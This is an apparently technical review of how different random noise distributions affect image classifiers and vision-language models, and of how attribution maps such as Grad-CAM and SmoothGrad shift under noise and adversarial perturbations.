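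Another of their results suggests non-linearity. In almost all the ImageNet experiments, either all 100 noise draws kept the label or all 100 switched it. With a flat boundary and a single rival class, symmetric noise that averages to zero can switch the label in at most half of the draws. A switch in every draw suggests that the noise moved the average margin, although several close rivals could also raise the share of switches above one half.

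The noise was also very weak. The OverFeat perturbations had an average standard deviation of 1.9 brightness levels out of 255, or 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment is evidence that the noise distribution can matter even when the variance is the same, but we can learn little from it about noise as coarse as black and white specks.

### Five noises on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

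Athreya and Rosen tested their vision transformer on Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and three other kinds. They also tested ResNet-50 on all five. The table shows both networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Noise | Setting | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| Uniform | not stated | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| Gaussian | σ = 0.1 | 63.0% | 91.5% |
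| Speckle | not stated | 59.0% | 94.5% |
| Poisson | not stated | 10.0% | 89.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper | 10% of pixels | 10.0% | 62.0% |

Salt-and-pepper noise did the most damage to the transformer and tied with Poisson noise as the worst for ResNet-50. But it was also 1.6 to 2.2 times as strong as the Gaussian noise, with a strength of √(0.1 × 0.25) = 0.158 in a mid-grey picture and √(0.1 × 0.5) = 0.224 in a black one. To match the strength of the Gaussian noise, the specks would have had to cover only 2% to 4% of the pixels.

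The strength of the noise alone could account for much of the gap. Athreya and Rosen also tested the transformer on CIFAR-10-C, a public set of damaged CIFAR-10 pictures with five levels of severity. Under the set's Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 88.7% at level 1 to 75.2% at level 3 and 68.3% at level 5, which is within about six percentage points of the transformer's accuracy under the specks.

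The other three noises are even harder to compare because their settings are missing. For example, if the uniform noise ranged from −0.1 to 0.1, its strength was only 0.058, which might explain why ResNet-50 was more robust to it than to Gaussian noise. The Poisson noise formula has an average of λx instead of x, so this noise also changed the images' brightness unless the researchers divided by λ afterwards.

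The ranking of the noises also differs between the two networks. Speckle lowered ResNet-50's score by 17 points (34 of 200 photographs) more than uniform noise did. It lowered the transformer's score slightly less than uniform noise did, but that difference is only three photographs and could easily be chance.

The transformer lost far less accuracy than ResNet-50 under every type of noise, but this compares two particular networks, not two designs in general. ResNet-50 seems to have been unusually sensitive to noise. The smaller ResNet-18 in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained only on clean images, still labelled about 25% of CIFAR-10 images correctly with specks on 20% of the pixels.

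### A vision-language model

The settings in *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (Rossigneux, Kucher and colleagues, 2026) allow a better comparison. The researchers studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model that turns a picture into 576 tokens (lists of numbers that each describe one patch) and passes them to a language model. They compared four pruning methods, which save computing time by keeping only some of the tokens. Each method kept 16, 50 or 144 tokens and was tested on MM-VET, a set of open-ended questions about pictures. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

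The table gives the average score over the twelve combinations of pruning method and token number. The strengths are calculated after clipping, and each range covers pixels from mid-grey to black or white.

| Noise | Strength | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.283 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 0.34–0.36 | 0.261 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.43–0.51 | 0.224 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 20% of pixels | 0.22–0.32 | 0.245 |
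| Salt-and-pepper, 30% of pixels | 0.27–0.39 | 0.238 |
| Salt-and-pepper, 50% of pixels | 0.35–0.50 | 0.209 |

Salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels is weaker than Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 at every level of brightness, yet the score was lower with salt-and-pepper noise in all twelve combinations. Greater strength therefore cannot explain the lower scores here.

It may not come from heavy tails either. Rossigneux and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the red, green and blue values independently, but each speck turned a whole pixel black or white. Independent changes to the three colours partly cancel out in the pixel's overall brightness. At mid-grey, the two kinds of noise therefore change brightness by almost the same amount, about 0.21 for the Gaussian noise and 0.22 for the 20% specks.

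Single scores also vary too much to support fine distinctions. One pruning method scored 0.211 at σ = 0.1 and 0.238 at σ = 0.5, although the noise was five times as strong. The twelve combinations use the same questions and model, so they are not independent confirmations.

The choice of questions affects how much damage a noise test detects. On ScienceQA-IMG, a multiple-choice benchmark, the researchers' pruning method scored 68.8% on clean images with 144 tokens and 64.0% at σ = 3, where the noise hides almost all of the picture. A model can answer many of these questions from the text alone.

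Noise can also change how the model processes an image without much effect on its answers. One pruning method keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, a weight the image encoder computes for each patch. Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 replaced about 13 of its top 15 tokens, but scores hardly changed. Rossigneux and colleagues explain that neighbouring patches are similar, so one token can substitute for another.

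### The noises in ImageNet-C

The standard benchmark for corrupted images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. Three of the 15 are types of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), and the rest include blur, fog, low contrast and compression.

The benchmark's score for a network is its total error over the five levels divided by AlexNet's. ResNet-50 scored 80% on Gaussian noise, 82% on shot noise and 83% on impulse noise, while VGG-19 scored 89%, 91% and 95%. All five VGG and ResNet networks in the original results did worst on impulse noise out of the three. These networks are now old, and the differences are small. The scores also don't show which noise is hardest, because each noise's score is divided by a different AlexNet error.

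*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports plain accuracies for Inception v3, another convolutional network. Averaged over the five severity levels, its accuracy was 40.3% under Gaussian noise, 38.7% under shot noise and 38.0% under impulse noise, compared with 75.9% on clean images. The similarity between the three noises partly reflects the benchmark's settings. Each noise has its own severity scale, so level 3 of one need not have the same strength as level 3 of another.

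Hendrycks and Dietterich designed a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, to measure changes in the predicted label. It contains sequences of more than 30 slightly altered copies of each photograph. Two of its ten kinds of change are noise, Gaussian and shot. Neither resembles salt-and-pepper noise, so a good result on ImageNet-P is not evidence that labels are stable under that noise.

### Which wrong labels noisy images receive

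Strong noise often biases a network towards one label. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) tested how three older networks and five people sorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and bottle. The people saw each photograph for a fifth of a second. The researchers then added uniform noise, measured by its width, the largest possible change to a pixel.

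At a noise width of 0.1 (a strength of 0.058), accuracy fell from 90% to 44% for VGG-16, from 82% to 34% for GoogLeNet, and from 70% to 19% for AlexNet, but only from 81% to 75% for people. At a width of 0.6 or more, AlexNet and GoogLeNet labelled practically every picture "bottle". The most frequent label usually differed between networks and between kinds of damage, and it did not simply depend on how common each category was in the training data.

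A follow-up paper, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), found the same with the deeper ResNet-152. The network labelled almost all pictures with strong uniform noise "bottle", but chose "dog" or "bird" when the researchers scrambled the positions of the picture's wave patterns (phase noise). People's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories.

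Flip rates are misleading when a network gives many noisy images the same label. If it labels every noisy image a bottle, photographs of bottles have a flip rate of zero and seem perfectly stable, even though the network can no longer recognize anything. This may explain ResNet-50's 10.0% accuracy in Athreya and Rosen's test. Their sample had 20 photographs from each of ten classes, so a network that gave the same label every time would score exactly 10%.

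Weaker noise tends to make classifiers confuse similar classes. Athreya and Rosen looked at how the last layers of the transformer grouped the photographs. Under Gaussian noise, most classes remained distinct, but cats began to overlap with dogs and cars with trucks. Salt-and-pepper noise made many more pairs of classes overlap.

Some cases suggest that which wrong label a classifier gives depends on the kind of noise as well as the picture. Yu, Tuttle and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Powered GUI Attack and Its Defensive Methods*, added noise to the icons of four web browsers to hide them from a detection program. The program labeled the Opera icon as Firefox with 76% confidence when they added Gaussian noise, and as Chrome with 74% confidence when they added Poisson noise. This is weak evidence because it concerns one icon and the researchers did not match the strengths of the two kinds of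 noise.

### Training on one noise and testing on another

Training a network on images that contain a particular kind of noise can help it label other images with that noise correctly. In *The Role of Noisy Data*, the ResNet-18 labelled only about 25% of images correctly when 20% of their pixels had specks. Its accuracy on these images rose to about 91% when 10% to 20% of its training images had such specks, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 91% to 92%.

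Specks may even be easier to learn than Gaussian noise of similar strength. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that a larger network, trained and tested on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25, reached only 62.2% accuracy. The 20% specks are about as strong, at 0.22 to 0.32. The two results come from different networks and training methods, but the smaller network scored 29 points higher on specks even though it was less accurate on clean images. A likely reason is that specks leave 80% of the pixels intact and a trained network can learn to ignore the rest, while Gaussian noise changes every pixel a little.

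Training a network on one kind of noise does not always help it with another. Geirhos and colleagues (2018) trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on the 16 categories, each on images with one kind of distortion. Every network beat people on the distortion it was trained on. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two noises look alike to people.

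Networks trained on more varied images still did poorly on noise they had not seen. The researchers trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each, one leaving out only uniform noise and the other leaving out only salt-and-pepper noise. Their accuracy on the omitted noise was 11% to 14%, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Geirhos and colleagues made the test harder by turning each picture grey and reducing its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. The lower contrast makes the noise over three times as strong relative to the picture. A network that had learned to ignore specks in full-contrast photographs was therefore tested on faint grey pictures as well as unfamiliar noise. The two networks trained on many kinds of damage had low-contrast pictures in their training data, but these rarely had noise as well.

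*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* found much better transfer. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise whose σ varied from zero to a maximum, and tested them on the other noises in CIFAR-10-C. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five severity levels and includes low contrast for comparison.

| Training images | Speckle | Shot | Impulse | Low contrast |
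|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 62.8% | 59.3% | 53.3% | 92.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 91.1% | 91.8% | 81.5% | 58.9% |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.4 | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 41.5% |
| Adversarial perturbations | 81.8% | 82.8% | 68.8% | 77.0% |

Training on weak Gaussian noise helped most with shot noise and speckle, which also change most pixels by small amounts. Accuracy on impulse noise remained ten points lower. With stronger training noise, the gap disappeared, perhaps because the training images then included large changes to single pixels. On ImageNet, training with σ up to 0.4 raised Inception v3's accuracy from about 39% to about 67% on all three types of noise.

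The two studies are compatible if transfer depends on how similar the noises are and how severe the test is. Networks trained on clean images still labelled more than half of the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, but scored close to chance on the noisy pictures used by Geirhos and colleagues. Gaussian noise with a wide range of strengths also includes both small and large pixel changes, while uniform noise keeps every change within a fixed range and salt-and-pepper noise turns the affected pixels fully black or white.

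Even when training on Gaussian noise transfers well to other noise, light image compression can remove most of the gain. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, which slightly alters the noise. On these files, the gain from Gaussian training shrank from about 28 points to between 3 and 5. At the strongest level of Gaussian noise, the trained network was correct on 57% of the uncompressed images and only 10% of the compressed ones. It correctly classified one noisy photograph as a space shuttle with 99% confidence, but classified the compressed copy as a submarine. People can hardly see the difference. The network had apparently adapted to the exact pixel-level texture of the noise.

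The 2026 ResNet-18 study tested each network only on clean images and on the kind of noise it was trained on, so the study doesn't show how well robustness transfers to other kinds of noise.

### Fine and coarse patterns

Noise can also differ in spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across the image. Fine grain has high spatial frequencies, and soft blotches have low ones. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and has the same variance everywhere spreads its power evenly over all frequencies, whether its distribution is Gaussian, uniform or Laplace. Frequency therefore cannot explain differences in the effects of these noises at equal strength, but it matters when noise has a spatial pattern.

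The low-contrast results in the table suggest that training on noise may make a network more robust to fine damage but less robust to coarse damage. Training on Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1 improved accuracy under all three noises but reduced it from 92.2% to 58.9% under low contrast, and from 90.4% to 71.5% under fog. Fog and low contrast add no grain but weaken the differences between large areas. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail may depend more on those differences. This is only an inference from accuracies, since fog and low contrast are not random noise and differ from grain in other ways too.

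A more direct test in the same paper used handwritten digits. The researchers took Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 and kept only the part in the 100 directions along which the digit images vary most. This filtered noise looks more like faint, random pen strokes than grain. An ordinary network correctly classified 96.9% of the images with the full noise but only 63.3% with the filtered noise.

The filtering keeps 100 of 784 dimensions, which should have reduced the noise strength from 0.3 to about 0.11 before clipping. In a linear classifier, removing part of the Gaussian noise can never raise an image's flip rate, because on average the margin changes by the same amount or less. The result therefore suggests that the network responds non-linearly, unless the researchers scaled the noise back up after filtering, which they do not mention.

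The spatial pattern of the noise made no such difference to the vision-language models tested in *Same Answer, Different Representations*. Objects in photographs vary in size and position far more than digits do, so noise may be less likely to resemble the features those models use.

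## Attribution maps compared before and after noise

If noise changes a label by disturbing the part of the image the classifier relies on, the disturbance might show up in an attribution map. To check this, researchers compute a map for the clean image, add noise, compute a second map with the same network and method, and measure how much the two differ. The result depends on how they measure the difference and which label they compute the second map for.

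### Four ways to compare two maps

Suppose an attribution map scores five regions of an image 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1. After noise, the same regions score 10, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Multiply the paired scores, add up the products and divide by the L2 norms of both maps | 0.92 |
| Rank correlation | Rank the regions in each map and correlate the ranks | 0 |
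| Top-two overlap | Regions in both top twos, divided by regions in either | 0.33 |
| Change in spread | Compare the standard deviations of the scores | 0 |

The cosine similarity is high because the largest score dominates it, and that score has not changed. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the regions, so reversing the last four brings it to zero. The spread does not depend on location. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that scrambling a map's pixels does not change measures based only on the distribution of scores.

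The measures also give different values for unrelated maps. Two unrelated maps have a rank correlation of about zero, but if their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their cosine similarity is about 0.75. If the maps are 224 by 224 pixels, their 500 highest-scoring pixels overlap by about 0.5%. A cosine similarity of 0.8 can therefore be close to chance, while an overlap of 10% is far above it.

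Many studies also use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps in small windows and equals 1 when the maps are identical. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs and compared their maps for the same test images (*On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, 2024). The Grad-CAM maps had an average SSIM of 0.87, but their top 500 pixels overlapped by only 11%.

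*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) reports several measures for damaged photographs of birds. The model scores each photograph for 112 attributes, then calculates the label from these scores. The table compares the attribute scores before and after three kinds of damage, at severity levels that left the model with similar accuracy. The model was 78% accurate on clean photographs.

| Damage | Accuracy | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Top-five overlap |
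|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, level 3 | 36% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 39% | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| JPEG compression, level 5 | 31% | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |

The similarities are nearly the same for noise, blur and compression, which suggests that they mostly reflect the amount of damage rather than the kind. These are attribute scores rather than attribution maps, but a map comparison could have the same limitation.

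### The old label or the new one

An attribution map explains the score of one class, so if noise changes the label from "cat" to "dog", the second map can explain either the cat score or the dog score. Smilkov and colleagues computed maps for two classes in the same photograph, such as a cat and a dog, and plotted the difference between the maps. A good map should concentrate on the animal whose class it explains. Comparing the cat map of the clean image with the dog map of the noisy one would therefore show a large shift even if the noise had changed neither map.

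Computing four maps, one for each class on both the clean and noisy images, separates the effect of the noise from the effect of changing the class. Comparing the two cat maps shows how the noise changed the evidence for the old label, and comparing the two dog maps shows the same for the new label. The difference between the cat and dog maps on the clean image shows how much of the shift comes from changing the class.

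*Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps* (2025) counts only noisy copies that keep the original label, which makes the maps comparable. Its stability measure is the largest ratio, over these copies, of the change in the map to the change in the image. Because the measure excludes label flips, it cannot show whether maps shift more when the label changes.

### Adversarial perturbations and Gaussian noise in VGG-16

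*NoiseCAM* (Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2023) compared how adversarial perturbations and Gaussian noise shift the attribution maps of VGG-16. The researchers ran an attack program called DLFuzz on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. DLFuzz looks for changes that mislead the network and also activate as many of its units as possible. It found at least one successful perturbation for 48% of the photographs. The researchers scaled each perturbation to 25%, 50%, 100%, 200% and 400% of its original size.

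For each perturbation, they drew Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation, and therefore the same strength. They computed Grad-CAM heatmaps at every convolutional layer for the clean, adversarial and noisy images, and measured the cosine similarity between the clean heatmap and each of the other two. Unlike standard Grad-CAM, their formula uses derivatives with respect to the layer's parameters and keeps only the signs, so it discards the size of each contribution.

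Adversarial perturbations and Gaussian noise both shifted the heatmaps, but the adversarial perturbations shifted them more. The shifts tended to be larger in deeper layers, and the first layer of the fifth and last block was especially sensitive to both. The Gaussian noise rarely changed the label.

Perturbations at 25% of their original size shifted the heatmaps more than those at 200% or 400%, so the shift did not simply follow the strength of the attack. The paper does not report how many of the weakened perturbations still changed the label.

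Tan and colleagues also counted how often an attack "compromised" a layer, meaning that it shifted the heatmap by more than the median shift under Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise exceeds this median half the time by definition, so the reported rate of about 80% for the strongest attacks is well above the baseline. For the weakest attacks, the paper inconsistently gives about 40% in one sentence and 80% in the next.

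Tan and colleagues also don't specify which label the heatmaps explain, writing only that they used the score of "a selected category". If this was the predicted class, most heatmaps of successful adversarial images explained a new label, while most heatmaps of noisy images still explained the old one. The change of class would then account for part of the larger shift under attack.

Even at equal strength, the adversarial perturbations differed from the Gaussian noise in other ways. They formed clusters, while the noise was spread evenly over the picture, and the attack program had chosen their direction to mislead the network. Shuffling the pixels of each perturbation, as Tabacof and Valle did, would have removed the clusters. The experiment used no random noise other than Gaussian, so it provides no evidence on whether salt-and-pepper or Laplace noise shifts heatmaps more than Gaussian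 noise of equal strength.

NoiseCAM, the second method and the one named in the paper's title, detects adversarial images from an early layer. It uses the weights from two existing techniques, Grad-CAM++, which gives each feature map a single weight, and LayerCAM, which gives every cell its own weight. NoiseCAM subtracts the cell weights from the single weight, multiplies the result by the feature map, adds up all the maps and removes negative totals. In an example with a space shuttle, the result was blank for the clean image and the one with Gaussian noise, but showed clusters for an adversarial image that VGG-16 labelled "lampshade". The program treats an image as adversarial if it finds more than three clusters.

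NoiseCAM was more accurate overall than a detector based on heatmap shifts, which missed more adversarial images but raised fewer false alarms. It is unclear whether NoiseCAM would also ignore heavy-tailed noise, whose large changes to single pixels might produce clusters.

### The spread of scores

An attack can also change how widely a map's scores vary. In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) replaced each pixel value in turn with zero and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell, which gives an occlusion map with the smallest possible patch. Each map is computed for the label the network gives that image, so an adversarial image's map is computed for the new, wrong label.

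On CIFAR-10, the scores varied more widely for adversarial images than for natural ones. This was true whether the researchers measured the spread by the standard deviation, the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the middle score) or the interquartile range (the distance between the scores a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking). Most adversarial images had a wider spread than a typical natural image, so the method did not need the clean original for comparison.

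Small margins may explain much of this. With two classes, the probability p of the predicted class changes by about p(1 − p) times any small change in the margin. This factor is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.0099 when p is 99%. The same small change in the margin therefore produces a score about 25 times as large near the decision boundary as at 99%, and the spread grows by the same factor. Attacks that look for the smallest successful change usually stop just past the boundary, where the margin is small.

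The results for high-confidence attacks fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues found that the spread at the output layer no longer detected attacks well when attackers pushed the wrong label's score higher, so they added the spread of scores for units in the middle layers. On CIFAR-10, with a threshold that rejected 1% of natural images, the extended method caught 86% of one attack's images for a ResNet but only 33% for a DenseNet, another convolutional network.

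If small margins cause the wider spread, noisy images close to the boundary should show it too. Testing this would require noisy images with the same margins as the adversarial ones, so comparing natural images with adversarial ones is not enough.

### Attention under three kinds of random noise

*Discerning the Chaos* (Jain, Roy and colleagues, 2024) examines maps of the attention weights in the last attention layer of a vision transformer that labels faces as male or female. Attention weights are not specific to a class, so the map describes the same quantity even when the label changes. The weights also do not measure how much a patch contributes to the score.

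The random noises had little effect on accuracy. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the transformer labelled 99.6% of clean images correctly, 97.8% with Gaussian noise, 98.1% with salt-and-pepper noise and 97.8% with speckle. Under projected gradient descent, its accuracy was 0.4%. The paper does not describe matching the noise strengths, so these small differences cannot be used to rank the noise distributions by their effect on accuracy.

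Jain and colleagues report that random noise changed attention slightly and lowered confidence even when the label stayed the same. In one such case, Gaussian noise lowered confidence by 25%. This fits the earlier finding that noise can shrink a margin without flipping the label. However, they judged the attention maps by eye on two example faces, which is too little evidence to link the change in attention to the loss of confidence.

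### Maps that shift while the label stays the same

Attribution maps can change a great deal even when the prediction hardly changes. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image in small steps towards a noisy copy with σ = 0.01 that looked the same to people. The network labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. In a piecewise linear network, a tiny change can move an image into a different piece, where the score is almost the same but has a different slope.

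The instability also affects methods that don't use derivatives. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) added Gaussian noise to handwritten digits. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the maps varied considerably. Some of the largest changes were in occlusion maps and in LIME, a method that hides random groups of pixels and estimates how much each group contributes. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) constructed perturbations that substantially changed the map without changing the label.

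*Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that, for a classifier that detects AI-generated images, noise of σ = 0.03 reordered the importance of pixels almost arbitrarily under three gradient-based methods. The researchers also tested constant maps, which are perfectly stable because they ignore the image, so stability alone is not evidence that a map is correct. The constant maps also had a slightly smaller gap between the predicted and actual effects of changing the image than the best of the three methods.

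Some of the instability in gradient maps comes from the network. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, added Gaussian noise to 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared the maps before and after, using both ordinary versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and versions trained on adversarial examples. The average rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained networks. For one photograph of a goblet, the structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps was 0.47 with the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.81 with the adversarially trained one. A large shift in a gradient map may therefore mean only that the network's gradients change quickly between similar images.

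### Settings, training runs and sanity checks

The settings of an attribution method can change a map as much as noise does. Bansal and colleagues made occlusion maps of a tennis ball on a black background. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of up to 29 pixels gave a blank map, because each one hid too little of the ball to lower the score much. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball. LIME maps often changed when only the random seed was different.

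A before-and-after comparison should use the same settings and random seed for both maps. Running the attribution method twice on the clean image with different seeds shows how much its output varies by chance. A shift under noise means little unless it is clearly larger than the variation between those two maps.

Maps also differ between networks that have learned the same task equally well. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of training images, and all were 87% to 89% accurate. For each attribution method, they divided the L2 norm of the average map by the norm of the standard deviations across the networks.

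If this signal-to-noise ratio is s, the cosine similarity between the maps of two copies should be about s²/(1 + s²), which is the value in the last column of the table. SHAP estimates each part's contribution by hiding many different combinations of parts.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
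| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

Grad-CAM was the only method with a ratio above 1 on any network. Part of its lead may come from having no negative scores, since even unrelated maps would have a ratio of 1.73 if their scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coarse comparisons can also be more stable. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divided Grad-CAM maps into a grid of 16 by 16 regions and found that correlations between the region scores of different models stayed stable across training seeds.

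A before-and-after comparison is still valid despite these differences between training runs, because both maps come from the same network. But the differences limit how far its result applies to other networks. For example, the regions that shift in one trained VGG-16 may not shift in another.

A more basic test is whether a map depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorize its training images instead of learning what the classes look like. A useful map should change in both cases.

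Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests, but Guided Backpropagation failed. This method discards negative values as it traces the score back through the layers. Its maps hardly changed even after the researchers randomized the weights, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector. A Guided Backpropagation map that stays the same after noise is therefore no evidence that the network still relies on the same region.

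The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the scores. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. They explain that multiplying by the pixel values reproduces the structure of the image. Comparing absolute scores can therefore hide a change from evidence for a class to evidence against it.

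Whether a method passes the weight test can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad reduces the instability of gradient maps by averaging over noisy copies of the image. For an image x and class c, the map is

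(1/n) Σ M_c(x + gᵢ),

where M_c is the gradient map for class c, n is the number of copies and each gᵢ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the brightness range gave the clearest maps, and that more than 50 copies made little visible difference. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses similar settings, with noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 copies.

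*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that a SmoothGrad map is in effect the gradient of the class score averaged over Gaussian noise, rather than of the original score. Noise of σ = 0.1 can change many labels, as it did for Athreya and Rosen's ResNet-50. A SmoothGrad map for "frog" may therefore include the gradients of many noisy copies that the network no longer labels "frog".

Smoothing makes maps more consistent but moves them away from the original gradient. Ye and Farnia proved that the difference between the smoothed map and the original gradient has an upper limit proportional to σ, and they found that the difference itself also rose with σ on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the two ResNet-50 networks trained on separate data, smoothing with σ = 0.15 raised the top-500 overlap of the gradient maps from 6% to 12%.

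Smoothing can also hide differences between networks. Bansal and colleagues found that as they averaged over more copies, the maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 became more similar to the unsmoothed maps of the adversarially trained version. The SSIM rose by a factor of up to about 1.4, although the networks had not changed. A high similarity between SmoothGrad maps made before and after adding noise may also come from the averaging.

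### Map shifts and the cause of label flips

Noise could shift even a perfectly reliable attribution map without flipping the label, because the network doesn't use the map to choose the label. The program calculates both from the same network and image, so noise can change either one without the other.

In a linear classifier, noise can flip the label without changing the gradient map for the old class, because that map consists of the weights, which are the same for every image. If the map is instead the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, noise can change the map without flipping the label. This happens in the earlier example of 10,000 weights of 0.01 and a margin of 4, if every pixel has a value of 0.04 and the constant b is zero. Gaussian noise of variance 1 changes the map almost completely, leaving a cosine similarity of about 0.04, but flips the label in only 3 of 100,000 draws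 because the changes mostly cancel out when summed.

In a neural network, comparing attribution maps before and after noise can still show whether map shifts and label flips occur together. A fair comparison would add different random noise of equal strength to many copies of one image, compute every map for the original label, and compare the copies whose labels flipped with those whose labels did not. Tan and colleagues do not report such a comparison. If the flipped copies had larger map shifts, the shift could serve as a warning sign, which is how the PASA detector uses it.

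Such a link would still not show that damage to the highlighted region caused the flips. The noise covers the whole picture, so a change elsewhere could have flipped the label and altered the map as a side effect. Finding the cause requires adding noise only inside or only outside that region and checking whether the label changes.

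## Experiments that disturb only the regions a classifier relies on

To test whether noise flips a label because it disturbs the relied-on region, an experimenter has to control where the noise lands.

### The inside-versus-outside design

The experimenter computes an attribution map for the label of a clean image and marks the highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 10%. They then add noise only to these pixels, only to an equally large region outside them, or only to an equally large region chosen at random. The noise energy (the sum of the squared changes) must be the same in all three cases after clipping. Because the regions are the same size, this also makes the noise strength per pixel equal. The experimenter measures the flip rate in each case and repeats the procedure for every noise distribution.

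The linear formula predicts how large the differences could be. Suppose the top 10% of pixels hold half of the total squared weight, and the margin equals the noise strength times the length of the weight vector. Gaussian noise confined to those pixels then flips the label in 7.9% of draws, compared with 0.08% for a typical random region and 0.001% for a typical region outside the top 10%. If the weight were spread evenly, all three rates would be 0.08%.

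A higher flip rate inside the region would not explain why some noise distributions flip labels more often than others. At equal strength, Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise put the same average energy into every part of the picture, so none disturbs the region the classifier relies on more than the others do. The region can still matter if it contains few pixels, because the noise inside it then averages out less and heavy tails have more effect. In that case, the distributions' flip rates should differ more inside the region than in a random one. Shot noise and speckle, however, put more energy into bright areas, which may or may not be the ones the classifier relies on.

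### Noise on the object or the background

The experiments closest to this design use Gaussian noise. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, hired workers to outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. On about 5,000 test photographs, they added noise to either the object or the background. They used seven noise strengths, from σ = 0.12 to 0.82, and ran each ten times.

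On average, noise on the object lowered accuracy more than noise on the background. There were many exceptions, especially among ships, where noise on the background often did more harm. Grad-CAM maps suggested that the networks relied on water and coasts. With equal strength per pixel, a larger region receives more total energy, so the researchers repeated the test with noise of equal L2 norm and reported similar results. This matches the total energy but not the strength per pixel, because the object and the background differ in area.

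The outlines follow human judgement, and a classifier may rely on something else. Attribution maps did not show whether it does. Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree across networks, although the networks differed widely in how much more they were harmed by noise on the object than by noise on the background.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, used regions closer to what networks detect. For each ImageNet class, they took the five most predictive features of an adversarially trained network and asked workers whether each feature was part of the object or only tended to appear with it. They defined the "core" region as the places where features judged to be part of the object were active. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 74% of clean images, 52% of images with noise of σ = 0.25 outside the core region, and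 12% of images with the same noise inside it.

Some of this large gap may come from differences in the area covered by noise. Singla and colleagues enlarged each core region by 30 pixels in every direction and did not equalize the noise energy. They also took the regions from a different network than the one they tested. *Salient ImageNet* (2021), the smaller study they built on, reports cases of the opposite pattern. In those cases, noise on features that accompany the object cut a ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on the object's own features cut it by at most 4.6%.

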